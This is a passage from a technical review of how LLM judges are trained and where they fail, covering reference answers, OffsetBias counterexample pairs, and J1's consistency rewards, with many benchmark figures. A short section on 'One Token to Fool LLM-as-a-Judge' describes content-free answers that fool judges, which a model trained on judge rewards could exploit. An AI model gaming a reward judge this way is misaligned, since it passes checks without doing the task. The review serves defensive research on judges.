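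More surprisingly, the mixed judge also beat the judge trained entirely without references when both were tested without them, by 0.99 points in agreement and 3.68 in consistency, though it had probably trained on half as many examples in that format. Training with references may teach a judge something about comparing answers that also helps when there are no references. But the judge trained only with references showed no such benefit, so the gain would have to depend on mixing the two formats. Each row comes from a single 7B model trained on 3,500 examples, and another training run might give a smaller gain or none.

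Zhu and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with LLaMA-7B as the starting model. When tested with references, the judge trained with reference drop reached 75.93% agreement and 74.77% consistency, compared with 75.15% and 74.08% for reference support. They don't report the reference-drop judge's results without references, the condition where the gain appeared in the first experiment. On prompts without references, a judge trained with all three methods beat one trained with the swap alone by 2.60 points of agreement and 2.78 of consistency. This suggests that mixing in references can help even when none is available at test time. The benefit may not last as the dataset grows, since the full judges trained on 100,000 examples agreed with GPT-4 less often than the plain ones.

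References also seem to matter less for larger judges. Among judges trained with all the methods on 100,000 examples, adding a reference at test time raised the 7B judge's agreement from 81.11% to 84.08%, but the 33B judge's only from 89.03% to 89.32%. The labels presumably differ between formats here too, so the size of each gain is uncertain. Consistency, which doesn't depend on labels, rose by 0.89 points for the 7B judge, 2.22 for the 13B and 1.01 for the 33B.

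No other group appears to have published a replication of the reference-drop comparison. Researchers have since mostly studied whether judges use a reference properly and how a bad reference affects their judgments.

### When references help

A reference can also help a prompted judge, but the judge often needs instructions on how to use it. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, tested 11 open models on five sets of human-labelled comparisons, with references mostly written by GPT-4o. Adding a reference to two existing prompts raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 74.0% and from 72.5% to 74.8%. Their own prompt, which tells the judge to check facts against the reference and to prefer the answer that better matches its quality, raised accuracy from 73.7% to 79.1%.

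That prompt also discourages content that goes beyond the reference. This should help against padded answers, but it could penalize a good answer for being more thorough than GPT-4o's. On these tests the benefit outweighed that risk, and one of the largest gains was 7.1 points on the adversarial part of LLMBar.

A judge must also be capable enough to use a reference answer. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) gave small Qwen3 models reference answers written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The 4B model's accuracy rose from 60.09% to 70.34% on difficult chat comparisons and from 77.06% to 85.65% on reasoning tasks. The 0.6B model's accuracy rose by less than two points on difficult chat, dropped slightly on reasoning, and fell from 63.97% to 57.12% on ordinary chat.

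On both of the harder categories, the 4B model did better when it reasoned before its verdict than when it had a reference, scoring 78.78% on difficult chat and 96.08% on reasoning. On safety questions it did better with a reference, scoring 90.00% against 87.70% with reasoning. Reasoning might therefore now provide some of the benefit that JudgeLM's small judges got from references, though Jayarao and colleagues didn't fine-tune their judges or test reasoning and references together.

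*Training an LLM-as-a-Judge Model* (2025) found that high-quality references could improve a fine-tuned judge called Themis on closed-ended tasks. References should help most on such tasks, because a closed-ended question has few acceptable answers and a single reference can cover them.

### When the reference is wrong or incomplete

Many judges don't follow references as readily as JudgeLM did in the bird example. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) took questions from four datasets and replaced the correct references with wrong ones. They asked 13 prompted judges to grade two answers against each wrong reference, one that matched it and one that matched the original. The task was to follow the reference, even if it was false.

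On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the reference was replaced with a random answer of the same general type. A judge that rejected every answer would score 50%, and the judges' main failure was rejecting answers that matched the false reference. GPT-4o scored 77.1% when the wrong reference was plausible. The loss nearly disappeared when the replacement matched the answer the judge itself would give, which suggests that the judges could do the task but relied on their own knowledge more than on the reference.

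Prompting only partly solved the problem. On SciQ with random replacements, firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop from 48.7 to 34.1 points, but asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2. GPT-5, a newer model, fell only from 97.6% to 95.3% without either prompt change. Larger models weren't reliably better, but the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 85.2%, compared with 49.3% for the ordinary version.

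Whether a judge should follow a reference that contradicts what it learned in training depends on the task. If a company has changed its refund policy, the judge should grade by the new policy even if it learned the old one. If someone has pasted in the wrong answer by mistake, a judge that ignores it may give the better verdict. Lee and colleagues measure only whether the judge follows the reference, so a judge can score low in their test because it detected that the reference was wrong.

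They suggest fine-tuning judges on examples where the correct verdict contradicts the model's prior knowledge, but didn't try it. JudgeLM's training differs somewhat, because its references come from the original question collections and are not deliberately chosen to conflict with that knowledge. If GPT-4 disregarded a reference when writing a label, JudgeLM would learn to disregard it too.

A reference can also be correct but incomplete. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) examines judges that look for unsupported sentences in summaries. A reference summary is one acceptable selection of facts from the article, so a judge that relies on it will flag a true sentence if the reference left that fact out. A judge given only the reference scored 0.552, slightly below the 0.565 of a judge given neither the reference nor the article. Even when given both, the judge wrongly flagged 70% of the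 faithful sentences, 39 points more than when given the article alone.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a similar trade-off in open-ended question answering. Judges without references tend to give wrong answers too much credit, while judges that rely on references alone give low scores to correct answers that the references omit. Averaging several judges doesn't fix this, because they all share the same gap. Reference drop doesn't fix it either, because it teaches a judge to work with or without a reference but not to recognize when the reference is incomplete.

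### Training on empty answers

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that judges sometimes accept answers that contain no solution, even when given a correct reference. They fixed this by adding counterexamples to the training data. They started with 160,000 examples, each containing a question, a reference, a model's response and a verdict from a larger model. For 20,000 of the questions, they had GPT-4o-mini write a new solution, kept only its first sentence and labelled it wrong. These sentences typically described what the solution would do without doing any of it.

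They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on all 180,000 examples. The best comparison is an earlier judge fine-tuned from the same model on only the original 160,000. Across ten kinds of empty answer and five sets of questions, the added examples cut the average false acceptance rate from 1.1% to 0.1%, and the highest rate from 11.5% to 2.9%. None of the test answers appeared in the added data, so the judge had learned more than a list of phrases to reject.

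Qwen2.5-7B without judge training accepted 12.6% of the empty answers on average, so ordinary fine-tuning had already removed most of the problem before the extra examples were added. Those examples mattered mainly for the remaining cases, which a model trained on the judge's rewards could still exploit.

Zhao and colleagues found little sign that adding 20,000 examples, all labelled as incorrect, made the judge too strict. Accuracy fell from 95.00% to 94.45% on VerifyBench, a test of judges that use references, and rose from 82.50% to 84.40% on its harder version. However, the added examples target answers with no content, and training a judge to reject complete, well-written answers that reach the wrong conclusion requires different examples.

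## OffsetBias: training on attractive wrong answers

In *OffsetBias*, Park, Jwa and colleagues (2024) trained a judge on pairs of answers in which the worse one is often longer or more polished. They added 8,504 of these pairs to about 268,000 ratings and comparisons of chatbot answers collected without special attention to bias. On a test of six biases, this judge got 85% of verdicts right, compared with 66% for a judge trained without the added pairs.

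### Finding the biases

To identify biases, Park and colleagues ran six judges, including GPT-4, Llama-3-8B and Auto-J, on existing benchmarks and read through the wrong verdicts, guessing in each case which feature had led the judge to choose the worse answer. They then found or wrote more examples with that feature. They accepted the bias as real if the judges consistently did worse on these examples, and rejected it if most judges did no worse. They don't say how large a drop in performance they required.

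Six biases passed. The first three examples in the table come from the paper and its published code, and the last three are invented to fit the paper's definitions.

| Bias | What the judge favours | Example of an attractive wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The longer answer | The user wants a quick story with the words "sailors" and "boat". The answer is a long adventure that uses neither. |
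| Concreteness | Figures, citations and technical terms | The user asks if exercise is good for mental health. The answer cites a 2019 study and suggests that exercise is a cure. |
| Empty reference | A response to text the user never supplied | The user writes only "explain like im 5". The answer summarizes some prostate cancer research. |
| Content continuation | Text that carries on from the input | The user wants the spelling corrected in the opening of a story. The answer writes the next paragraph. |
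| Nested instruction | A response to a question inside the input | The user wants "What is the capital of Peru?" translated into French. The answer is "Lima". |
| Familiar knowledge | A well-known fact or saying | The user wants a new ending for "The early bird catches". The answer is "the worm". |

On the sailors example, GPT-4o and five other judges chose the long story. One of them, Prometheus 2, explained that both answers included the required words.

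Other papers classify the biases differently. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives "authority bias" and "citation bias" as other names for concreteness bias. Zhou and colleagues, who later used OffsetBias as a baseline for their own method, treat bias toward citations and bias toward specific details as separate.

Park and colleagues rejected three suspected biases: toward bullet points, a friendly tone and answers that repeat words from the question. They had suspected the third because judges preferred "The area of the triangle is 30 square centimeters" to the correct "15cm²" for a triangle with a base of 5 cm and a height of 6 cm. Further examples didn't show the same pattern, so the judges may just have been bad at arithmetic.

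The rejection of bullet points is surprising, because other researchers have found strong layout bias. In Soumik's tests of five prompted judges, the preference for formatted text was the largest bias, ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 on a scale from −1 to 1. Perhaps layout sways a judge when two answers are otherwise close but rarely makes it overlook a serious error, which is what Park and colleagues tested for. The two studies also used different judges.

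### EvalBiasBench and LLMBar

Park and colleagues turned the examples from this process into a test called EvalBiasBench. It has 80 items, with 17 on length bias and between 12 and 14 on each of the other biases. They edited or replaced items until they all agreed that one answer was objectively better and that the wrong answer showed the intended bias. Each model judges every item with the answers in both orders, giving 160 verdicts.

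The researchers also tried to stop length from affecting the other five categories. On existing test pairs, the judge trained on ordinary data became noticeably less accurate once the wrong answer was more than twice as long as the right one. They therefore made sure that neither answer in these five categories was more than twice as long as the other.

A judge that guessed would get 50%, so weak judging alone can't explain why several scored far lower. PandaLM and the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 chose the wrong answer in every length item, in both orders. However, some items come from tests that Llama-3-8B, GPT-3.5 and Auto-J had already failed, so the benchmark may make these judges look worse than they are.

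The other main test is LLMBar, which Zeng, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following*. It has 419 pairs, each with one answer that follows the instruction and one that doesn't. The 100 "natural" pairs come from existing datasets. The other 319 are "adversarial", meaning that the wrong answer tends to have a better tone or format, and they fall into four groups:

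- Neighbor (134 pairs): the wrong answer is a good response to a similar instruction from the same dataset.
- GPTInst (92 pairs): the wrong answer is ChatGPT's response to a similar instruction that GPT-4 wrote.
- GPTOut (47 pairs): GPT-4 wrote the wrong answer after a direct request for something that looks good but is unhelpful or incorrect.
- Manual (46 pairs): the researchers wrote the pairs themselves.

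Zeng and colleagues kept an automatically generated adversarial pair only if ChatGPT judged it correctly in at most four of eight attempts, then checked the remaining pairs by hand. Two experts labelled a sample of 80 LLMBar pairs and agreed on 94% of them.

### Why asking for errors worked better than asking for biases

Park and colleagues first tried describing a bias to GPT-4 and asking for a wrong answer that would exploit it. They found it hard to get answers that had the right bias and were difficult enough to judge. Zeng and colleagues had a similar problem with GPTOut, where most of GPT-4's attempts were either correct or obviously wrong.

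Prompts that described the error worked better than prompts that described the bias. Park and colleagues don't explain why, but the likely reason is that GPT-4 writes long, detailed, confident answers without being asked. It can keep that style when the prompt specifies the error, whereas a prompt that specifies the bias asks it to imitate an attractive style and find a convincing mistake at the same time.

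OffsetBias uses two methods to build pairs of better and worse answers, starting from instructions in four public datasets. The off-topic method adapts GPTInst. GPT-4 takes an instruction and writes a similar one whose correct answer would look right for the original but isn't. It then answers the new instruction as well as it can, and that answer becomes the worse one in the pair. In one example, the original instruction asks for ten things people can do to conserve energy, and the new one asks for ten ways households can reduce water use. GPT-4's answer about water has a heading and an explanation for each item, while the better answer is a plain list of ten energy-saving tips. In general, the better answer comes either from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, or from the original dataset.

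The erroneous method asks GPT-4 or Claude 3 Opus to answer the original instruction while planting one of five kinds of error. The model explains its planned error before writing the answer, and each prompt includes a worked example. The examples all use the instruction "Describe a type of bird":

- Include a wrong fact: the answer describes the kookaburra well but calls it native to Korea.
- Make the answer incomplete: it names the kookaburra and gives almost no description.
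- Add irrelevant parts: it begins with the kookaburra and drifts into Australian tourism.
- Omit necessary parts: the model lists what a good answer needs, then leaves some of it out, giving general information about birds.
- Deviate from the instruction: it explains what a bird is instead of describing one type.

The last two are hard to tell apart, and their example answers begin with the same sentence. The better answer in each of these pairs comes from the original dataset.

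### The two filters

GPT-4 then checked the results. For the erroneous method, it labelled each answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers discarded the correct ones. For the off-topic method, it only checked that the two instructions asked for different things. That doesn't quite guarantee a wrong answer, since some advice on saving hot water would also save energy.

The second filter removed easy pairs. Park and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and the judge trained on ordinary data choose the better answer in each pair, and discarded the pair if both chose correctly. The earlier calculation for swap augmentation showed that training on a pair a judge already gets right with confidence changes the judge very little. But GPT-3.5 is wrong on most adversarial LLMBar pairs, so if it did as badly here, the filter would have kept many pairs that the other judge already got right.

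A difficulty filter can also increase the share of wrong labels. Suppose 30 of 1,000 pairs are mislabelled because the supposedly bad answer is actually fine. If both judges get the same half of the other 970 right, the filter removes that half and keeps 485. It also keeps nearly all of the 30, because good judges disagree with a wrong label. The share of wrong labels then rises from 3% to almost 6%. Each mislabelled pair would train the judge to reject a good answer, and GPT-4's earlier check wouldn't catch errors that GPT-4 makes itself.

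Together, the checks removed about 60% of the generated pairs. Of the 8,504 that remained, 3,062 came from the off-topic method and 5,442 from the erroneous method. The OffsetBias pairs make up only 3% of the full training set but nearly 11% of the examples that compare two answers, because most of the ordinary data consists of scores for single answers.

### What the extra pairs achieved

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B twice, once on ordinary data and once with OffsetBias added. They used swap augmentation both times. The resulting judges output only their choice, without reasons, and cannot declare a tie. Every row of the table except the last gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

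| Test | Untrained Llama-3-8B | Ordinary data | Ordinary data + OffsetBias | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvalBiasBench, all items | 51.2 | 66.3 | 85.0 | 86.9 |
| – Length | 23.5 | 76.5 | 85.3 | 91.2 |
| – Concreteness | 53.6 | 92.9 | 100.0 | 92.9 |
| – Empty reference | 61.5 | 34.6 | 92.3 | 50.0 |
| – Content continuation | 79.2 | 83.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| – Nested instruction | 41.7 | 29.2 | 50.0 | 91.7 |
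| – Familiar knowledge | 58.3 | 75.0 | 83.3 | 95.8 |
| LLMBar, adversarial average | 44.8 | 63.7 | 76.3 | 79.0 |
| LLMBar, natural | 75.0 | 81.5 | 86.5 | 96.5 |
| MT-bench, human labels | 72.2 | 73.7 | 77.9 | 80.8 |
| Consistency, average of three benchmarks | 64.9 | 79.5 | 89.0 | 85.9 |

The middle two columns give the fairest comparison, because those judges differ only in the added pairs. OffsetBias raised the EvalBiasBench score by almost 19 points, or 30 of 160 verdicts. That gain is too large to be chance, even after accounting for each item counting twice. The judge also improved on MT-bench, whose pairs were not designed to mislead.

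Most of the improvement on length bias came from training on ordinary data, which raised the score from 23.5% to 76.5%. Adding OffsetBias raised it by less than 9 points more. Park and colleagues attribute the poor length scores of earlier fine-tuned judges to training sets in which the preferred answers are mostly long ones by GPT-4, but their own ordinary data evidently didn't have that effect.

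Training on ordinary data lowered the judge's score on two other biases, from 61.5% to 34.6% on empty references and from 41.7% to 29.2% on nested instructions. The drop on nested instructions is only three verdicts out of 24 and could easily be noise. The drop on empty references is seven out of 26, which is less likely to be noise. It may have happened because people comparing chatbot answers usually reward the one with more content, so the judge learned that asking the user a question is a poor response. A developer who measured only length bias would have concluded that ordinary preference data was fixing the judge's biases.

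With OffsetBias added, the judge got 24 of the 26 empty-reference verdicts right. The reason isn't obvious, since none of the five planted errors involves missing input. The off-topic pairs may have taught the judge to check whether an answer responds to what the user wrote. The judge scored only 50% on nested instructions, no better than guessing, while GPT-4o scored 91.7%.

### Which pairs helped with what

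Park and colleagues also trained judges with one ingredient left out. Their accuracy figures here cover all of LLMBar, including the natural pairs, so they are higher than the adversarial averages above. HHH is a set of 221 comparisons that test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The bottom row's accuracy figures are calculated from the paper's separate results for each subset.

| Training data | LLMBar accuracy | LLMBar consistency | HHH accuracy | HHH consistency | MT-bench accuracy | MT-bench consistency |
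|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 81.4 | 91.9 | 88.7 | 90.0 | 80.5 | 88.4 |
| No swapped copies | 76.4 | 88.5 | 88.5 | 93.2 | 78.7 | 88.3 |
| No off-topic pairs | 67.2 | 79.2 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 80.1 | 86.7 |
| No erroneous pairs | 77.6 | 88.1 | 83.3 | 93.7 | 77.1 | 80.7 |
| Ordinary data only | 69.1 | 82.6 | 84.6 | 83.7 | 76.2 | 78.6 |

The two kinds of pair helped on different tests. A judge trained without the off-topic pairs did slightly worse on LLMBar than one trained on ordinary data alone, despite having all 5,442 erroneous pairs. A judge trained without the erroneous pairs was less accurate on HHH than the one trained on ordinary data, and lost most of the gain on MT-bench. Park and colleagues conclude that the off-topic pairs mainly help with adversarial cases and the erroneous pairs help more widely.

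So a developer can't expect training on one kind of attractive wrong answer to protect a judge against the others. The gains also varied across LLMBar's subsets. Adding OffsetBias raised accuracy by 18.4 points on GPTInst and 16.8 on Neighbor, two subsets where the wrong answer responds to a different instruction. On GPTOut, where GPT-4 tried to write a bad answer to the right instruction, accuracy rose by only 1.0 point, or one verdict out of 94. That is disappointing because GPTOut's construction resembles the erroneous method, which supplied nearly two thirds of the new pairs.

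### Why verdicts change with the order

Swap augmentation directly targets position bias, but the off-topic pairs improved consistency on LLMBar more. Removing the swapped copies lowered consistency by 3.4 points, from 91.9% to 88.5%, while removing the off-topic pairs lowered it by 12.7 points, to 79.2%. The judge trained on ordinary data also had swapped copies in its training set, yet its verdict still depended on answer order in 17.4% of LLMBar pairs.

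The formula from the JudgeLM section gives a possible reason. A verdict changes with the order only when the position effect, b, outweighs the quality difference the judge detects, d. Training can therefore prevent reversals either by shrinking b or by increasing d, which happens when the judge learns to detect differences it had missed.

The LLMBar results can separate the two. Each test pair appears in both orders, so accuracy equals the share of pairs the judge gets right both times plus half the share on which its choice changes with the order. When trained without the off-topic pairs, the judge was right both times on about 57% of test pairs, wrong both times on 22% and inconsistent on 21%. When trained with them, the figures were 77%, 15% and 8%.

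A smaller b could make inconsistent pairs consistent, but it couldn't correct pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders, because there the judge preferred the wrong answer on content. The share of those pairs fell from 22% to 15%, so the off-topic pairs must have changed how the judge evaluated the answers. Many of its order-dependent verdicts were probably cases where it had failed to detect that an answer was off topic, so the verdict depended on position.

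By the same reasoning, swap augmentation shrank b and also lowered the share of pairs the judge got wrong in both orders, from about 18% to 15%. If the swapped copies doubled the number of comparisons, as Park and colleagues' description suggests, the extra training could explain part of this drop.

Evidence from prompted judges fits this account. Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 19.2 for Qwen3-8B. Reasoning models and the largest models generally had the smallest gaps, and stronger models should find it easier to tell which answer is better. But they may have a smaller b for unrelated reasons. Also, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family as Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a gap of 12.5 points.

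Forcing a judge to be consistent does less for accuracy. Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4 judge LLMBar pairs in both orders and then reconcile any conflicting verdicts. This raised consistency from 91.8% to 96.2% compared with asking once under the same rules, but accuracy fell from 83.7% to 83.0%.

On HHH, by contrast, removing the swapped copies raised consistency from 90.0% to 93.2%, and removing the erroneous pairs raised it to 93.7%. The gain from removing the swapped copies amounts to 7 of 221 pairs and may be noise, especially as each judge was trained only once. Removing the erroneous pairs also lowered accuracy by 5.4 points. The judge trained without them was wrong in both orders on about 14% of HHH pairs, up from 6%, so part of its higher consistency came from repeating the same mistake.

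### The risk of overcorrection

A judge trained on many long, detailed, wrong answers may start to distrust length and detail in general. Park and colleagues acknowledge that a collection of counterexamples naturally introduces the opposite bias, and that fighting one bias with another might be unstable. They say developers should therefore add OffsetBias to other preference data and never train on it alone.

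Mixing the two kinds of data should help, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60% of the 71,800 ordinary comparisons but in only 20% of the OffsetBias pairs. It would then be better in 56% of the combined data, making length a slightly weaker sign of quality. On OffsetBias alone, a judge could get 80% of the pairs right by always choosing the shorter answer. The right proportion depends on how biased the other data are, and Park and colleagues tested only one proportion. Some of the planted errors should also help, because they leave out necessary information and so give the judge practice at rejecting answers that say too little.

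The proportion also depends on the model being trained. Soumik found that some prompted judges leaned toward longer answers, while GPT-4o barely leaned either way and Claude leaned toward shorter ones. Training a judge like Claude on counterexamples to length bias could make it worse.

EvalBiasBench can't detect overcorrection, because the attractive answer is always the wrong one. A judge that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score on the length items. A better test would include pairs in which the longer answer is better. Soumik built some by cutting good answers short, and his five prompted judges chose the complete version 92% to 100% of the time. Park and colleagues didn't run such a test. The improvement on MT-bench is some evidence against overcorrection, since a judge strongly biased against long or detailed answers would probably have done worse there.

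Their experiment with a reward model is less reassuring. They took an existing model that outputs only a score, trained a second one on some of the same data plus OffsetBias, and averaged the two models' weights. On EvalBiasBench, accuracy on length bias rose from 41.2% to 82.4%, but accuracy on familiar knowledge fell from 91.7% to 58.3%, or from 22 correct verdicts to 14. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, the score rose from 65.1% to 80.7% for difficult chat and fell from 99.4% to 97.2% for ordinary chat. Park and colleagues suggest that their data may not cover every bias. They didn't average in a model trained without OffsetBias, so the averaging may have caused some of the gains or losses.

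Other developers have followed the advice to mix OffsetBias with other data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, included all 8,504 OffsetBias pairs in a training set of about 82,000, almost the same proportion as in Park and colleagues' comparisons. One of the resulting reward models ranked first on RewardBench in October 2024, but they changed too much else for the ranking to show how much OffsetBias contributed.

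### Did the judge just learn to reject GPT-4?

GPT-4 wrote 88% of the rejected answers in OffsetBias, and weaker models or the original datasets supplied the preferred ones. A judge could therefore do well in training by recognizing GPT-4's style and choosing the other answer. Park and colleagues see the imbalance as useful, because GPT-4 wrote most of the preferred answers in most other judges' training data. They admit they can't tell whether their judge improved by learning to detect errors or by learning to reject the qualities of GPT-4's writing.

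The paper's results favour the first explanation. GPT-4 wrote the wrong answers in GPTOut, so a judge that had only learned to reject GPT-4's style should have improved greatly there, but the trained judge got only one more verdict right. The largest gain was on GPTInst, where ChatGPT wrote the wrong answers. On MT-bench, GPT-4 was the strongest of the six models, so rejecting its answers should have lowered accuracy. Adding some pairs in which GPT-4's answer is correct and a weaker model's is wrong would remove most of the doubt.

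### How independent are the tests?

LLMBar is closely tied to OffsetBias. The off-topic method adapts the procedure behind GPTInst, and Park and colleagues accept that this similarity probably explains why removing the off-topic pairs hurt performance on LLMBar so much. They had also used LLMBar to look for biases, and they trained their judge mostly with LLMBar's prompt. The reward model's gain on difficult chat isn't independent evidence either, because most of that part of RewardBench comes from LLMBar.

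With 12 items in a category, one EvalBiasBench item changes the category's score by more than 8 points. The researchers selected or wrote the items themselves, and they acknowledge that real chatbots may not produce wrong answers like these. They recommend EvalBiasBench only as a supporting benchmark. They note that their list of biases isn't exhaustive and that some stronger models are less prone to them, although GPT-4o scored only 50% on empty references.

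The best outside evidence comes from *ReIFE* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2024), which tested the published OffsetBias judge along with dozens of other models. On InstruSum, a set of 411 comparisons of summaries written to specific instructions, the judge scored 74.8%, compared with 61.7% for Llama-3-8B without the OffsetBias training. InstruSum played no part in building OffsetBias, and its inputs average more than a thousand words, so the improvement isn't confined to tests that resemble the training data. Across all four *ReIFE* datasets, the 8B judge averaged 80.7%, slightly ahead of the prompted Llama-3-70B at 79.6%.

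Park and colleagues didn't test a judge trained on their ordinary data alone, so some of this gain may not come from the 8,504 extra pairs. But fine-tuning a judge doesn't always help on such tests. Prometheus 2, a judge fine-tuned from Mixtral without a comparable set of attractive wrong answers, scored 64.4% on InstruSum and 37.3% on the adversarial part of LLMBar, while Mixtral itself scored 68.7% and 58.9%.

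## J1 and Rubric-ARM: reinforcement learning with both answer orders

JudgeLM learned to judge by copying GPT-4's verdicts. Reinforcement learning instead rewards a judge for reaching correct verdicts through its own reasoning. The reward can also depend on being right in both answer orders, which penalizes position bias. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried this on an 8-billion-parameter judge in *J1*. The share of its verdicts that depended on the order fell from 36.8% to 28.7% on one benchmark, but its average accuracy didn't improve.

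### Copied reasoning and the judge's own

The usual reward depends only on the verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this the dominant way to train judges by reinforcement learning, and notes that it gives every word of the reasoning the same credit. A judge that reasons badly but reaches the right verdict earns as much as one that reasons well.

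Even so, reinforcement learning can improve on copying stronger models' reasoning. In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter judge first on such reasoning and then by reinforcement learning. It averaged 81.2% on three benchmarks, while the same starting model averaged 77.4% when fine-tuned to give the correct verdict without reasoning. About half of that gain came from the copied reasoning, which brought the judge to 79.2% before any reinforcement learning.

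Reasoning doesn't help on every kind of question. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) compares a 32B judge trained to reason with one trained on the same data to give only a verdict. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge did better on reasoning tasks (98.3% against 90.9%) but worse on difficult chat (81.1% against 85.1%). *mR3* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning worked less well than supervised fine-tuning for its multilingual judge.

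### Three rewards compared

A developer can try to counter position bias in at least three ways. They can show the judge each pair in one random order and give a reward of 1 for a correct verdict, show both orders and give the average of the two rewards, or show both orders and give a reward of 1 only if both verdicts are correct. The table gives the average reward per pair for three invented judges.

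| Judge | Random order | Average over both orders | Credit only if both are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the first answer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Guesses independently each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Always picks the better answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the both-right reward gives the biased judge a lower reward than the guesser. More generally, suppose a judge is right with probability m + g in one order and m − g in the other. The average reward is m for any g. If the two verdicts are independent, the chance that both are right is (m + g)(m − g) = m² − g², so depending on the order lowers the judge's expected both-right reward by g².

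On hard pairs, the random-order and average rewards can encourage position bias. Suppose X is the better answer in the formula from the JudgeLM section, but the judge leans toward the other answer on content (d = −1). Without position bias (b = 0), the judge is right 27% of the time in either order, so its average reward is 0.27. With b = 3, it is right 88% of the time when the better answer comes first and 2% when it comes second, which raises its average reward to 0.45. The both-right reward favours the unbiased judge instead, averaging 0.07 without the bias and 0.02 with it.

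Supervised training on swapped pairs doesn't have this problem, because its loss L is lowest at b = 0 for every d. When X is the better answer, the chance of being right in both orders equals e^(−L), so the both-right reward is also highest at b = 0 for every d.

However, the judge earns this reward less often. A judge that is right 20% of the time in each order is right in both only 4% of the time. Among five verdicts, at least one earns a plain correctness reward 67% of the time, but among five pairs of verdicts, at least one pair earns the both-right reward only 18% of the time. GRPO compares verdicts within a group, so there is no training signal when they all earn zero.

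### How J1 learns

Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta trained Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on 22,000 pairs of answers. For 17,000 of the pairs, they took users' requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. They made the worse answers by having a language model answer an altered request, much as in OffsetBias's off-topic method. The other 5,000 pairs are for math problems, and the worse answer in each pair reaches the wrong result.

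No teacher compares the two answers, so the labels can't contain a teacher's position bias. As with OffsetBias, a few labels may still be wrong.

Both orders of each answer pair appear in the same training batch, and the judge writes five verdicts per prompt. Besides a plain correctness reward, Whitehouse and colleagues tried a consistency reward, which is 1 when the judge is right in both orders and 0 otherwise. J1's prompt also includes an instruction not to let the order or length of the answers influence the verdict.

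The table shows results on PPE Correctness, which has about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions, and on JudgeBench, which has 350 harder pairs. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge trained on the same pairs with DPO. All figures are percentages.

| Judge | PPE: right in both | PPE: verdict changes | PPE: accuracy in each order | JudgeBench: right in both | JudgeBench: verdict changes | JudgeBench: accuracy in each order |
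|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, prompted | 30.2 | 44.1 | 54.7 / 54.1 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 67.4 / 42.3 |
| EvalPlanner-8B | 37.3 | 25.7 | 53.0 / 52.4 | 30.3 | 30.5 | 38.2 / 62.8 |
| J1-8B, one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 58.3 / 57.6 | 36.6 | 32.9 | 48.3 / 59.4 |
| J1-8B, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 59.2 / 58.4 | 42.0 | 27.7 | 63.1 / 51.4 |
| J1-8B, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.4 / 58.2 | 45.4 | 26.0 | 52.3 / 64.6 |
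| J1-70B, both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.9 / 72.3 | 60.0 | 20.6 | 68.9 / 72.6 |

### More consistent, but no more accurate

Putting both orders in the training data made almost no difference to consistency on PPE Correctness. The verdict changed on 36.8% of pairs when the answers were swapped, compared with 36.7% when the judge trained on one random order. The table of rewards would lead us to expect this, since a plain correctness reward is the same on average either way. On JudgeBench the share fell by 5.2 points, a difference of only 18 pairs.

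The consistency reward helped on PPE Correctness, where it lowered the share of verdicts that changed with answer order by 8.1 points. The share of pairs the judge got right in both orders rose by 4.8 points. By subtraction, the share it got wrong in both orders rose by 3.3 points. Average accuracy fell from 58.8% to 58.3%.

So the reward seems to have reduced b without increasing d. When position has less influence, the judge picks the answer it already favored on content, which is right only slightly more often than wrong. OffsetBias's off-topic pairs, by contrast, lowered the share of LLMBar pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders.

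The JudgeBench results suggest that some general position bias remained. With the consistency reward, the judge was 12.3 points more accurate in one order than in the other. Without it, the gap was 11.7 points in the opposite direction. The judge may simply have switched which position it favoured.

Another J1 experiment gives a rough idea of the noise. Whitehouse and colleagues added a penalty for wrong verdicts, and the share of JudgeBench pairs judged correctly in both orders rose from 42.0% to 44.9%. But GRPO normally subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its spread, so changing a wrong verdict's reward from zero to a negative number should have no effect. If they used the normal formula, most of the 2.9-point rise is noise, and the consistency reward's 3.4-point gain on JudgeBench could be noise too. The result on PPE Correctness is more reliable because the test is much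 larger.

Whitehouse and colleagues' main models don't use the consistency reward. The scores they report for J1-8B and J1-70B match the versions trained on both orders with the plain correctness reward. They selected models by accuracy on RewardBench, measured in a single random order, so the selection didn't reward consistency.

Model size had a larger effect than the consistency reward. The 70B judge trained without the reward changed its verdict on 21.9% of PPE Correctness pairs, compared with 28.7% for the 8B judge trained with it. EvalPlanner-8B changed its verdict on 25.7% of pairs, less often than any version of J1-8B, but it was also less accurate.

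### A judge that scores one answer at a time

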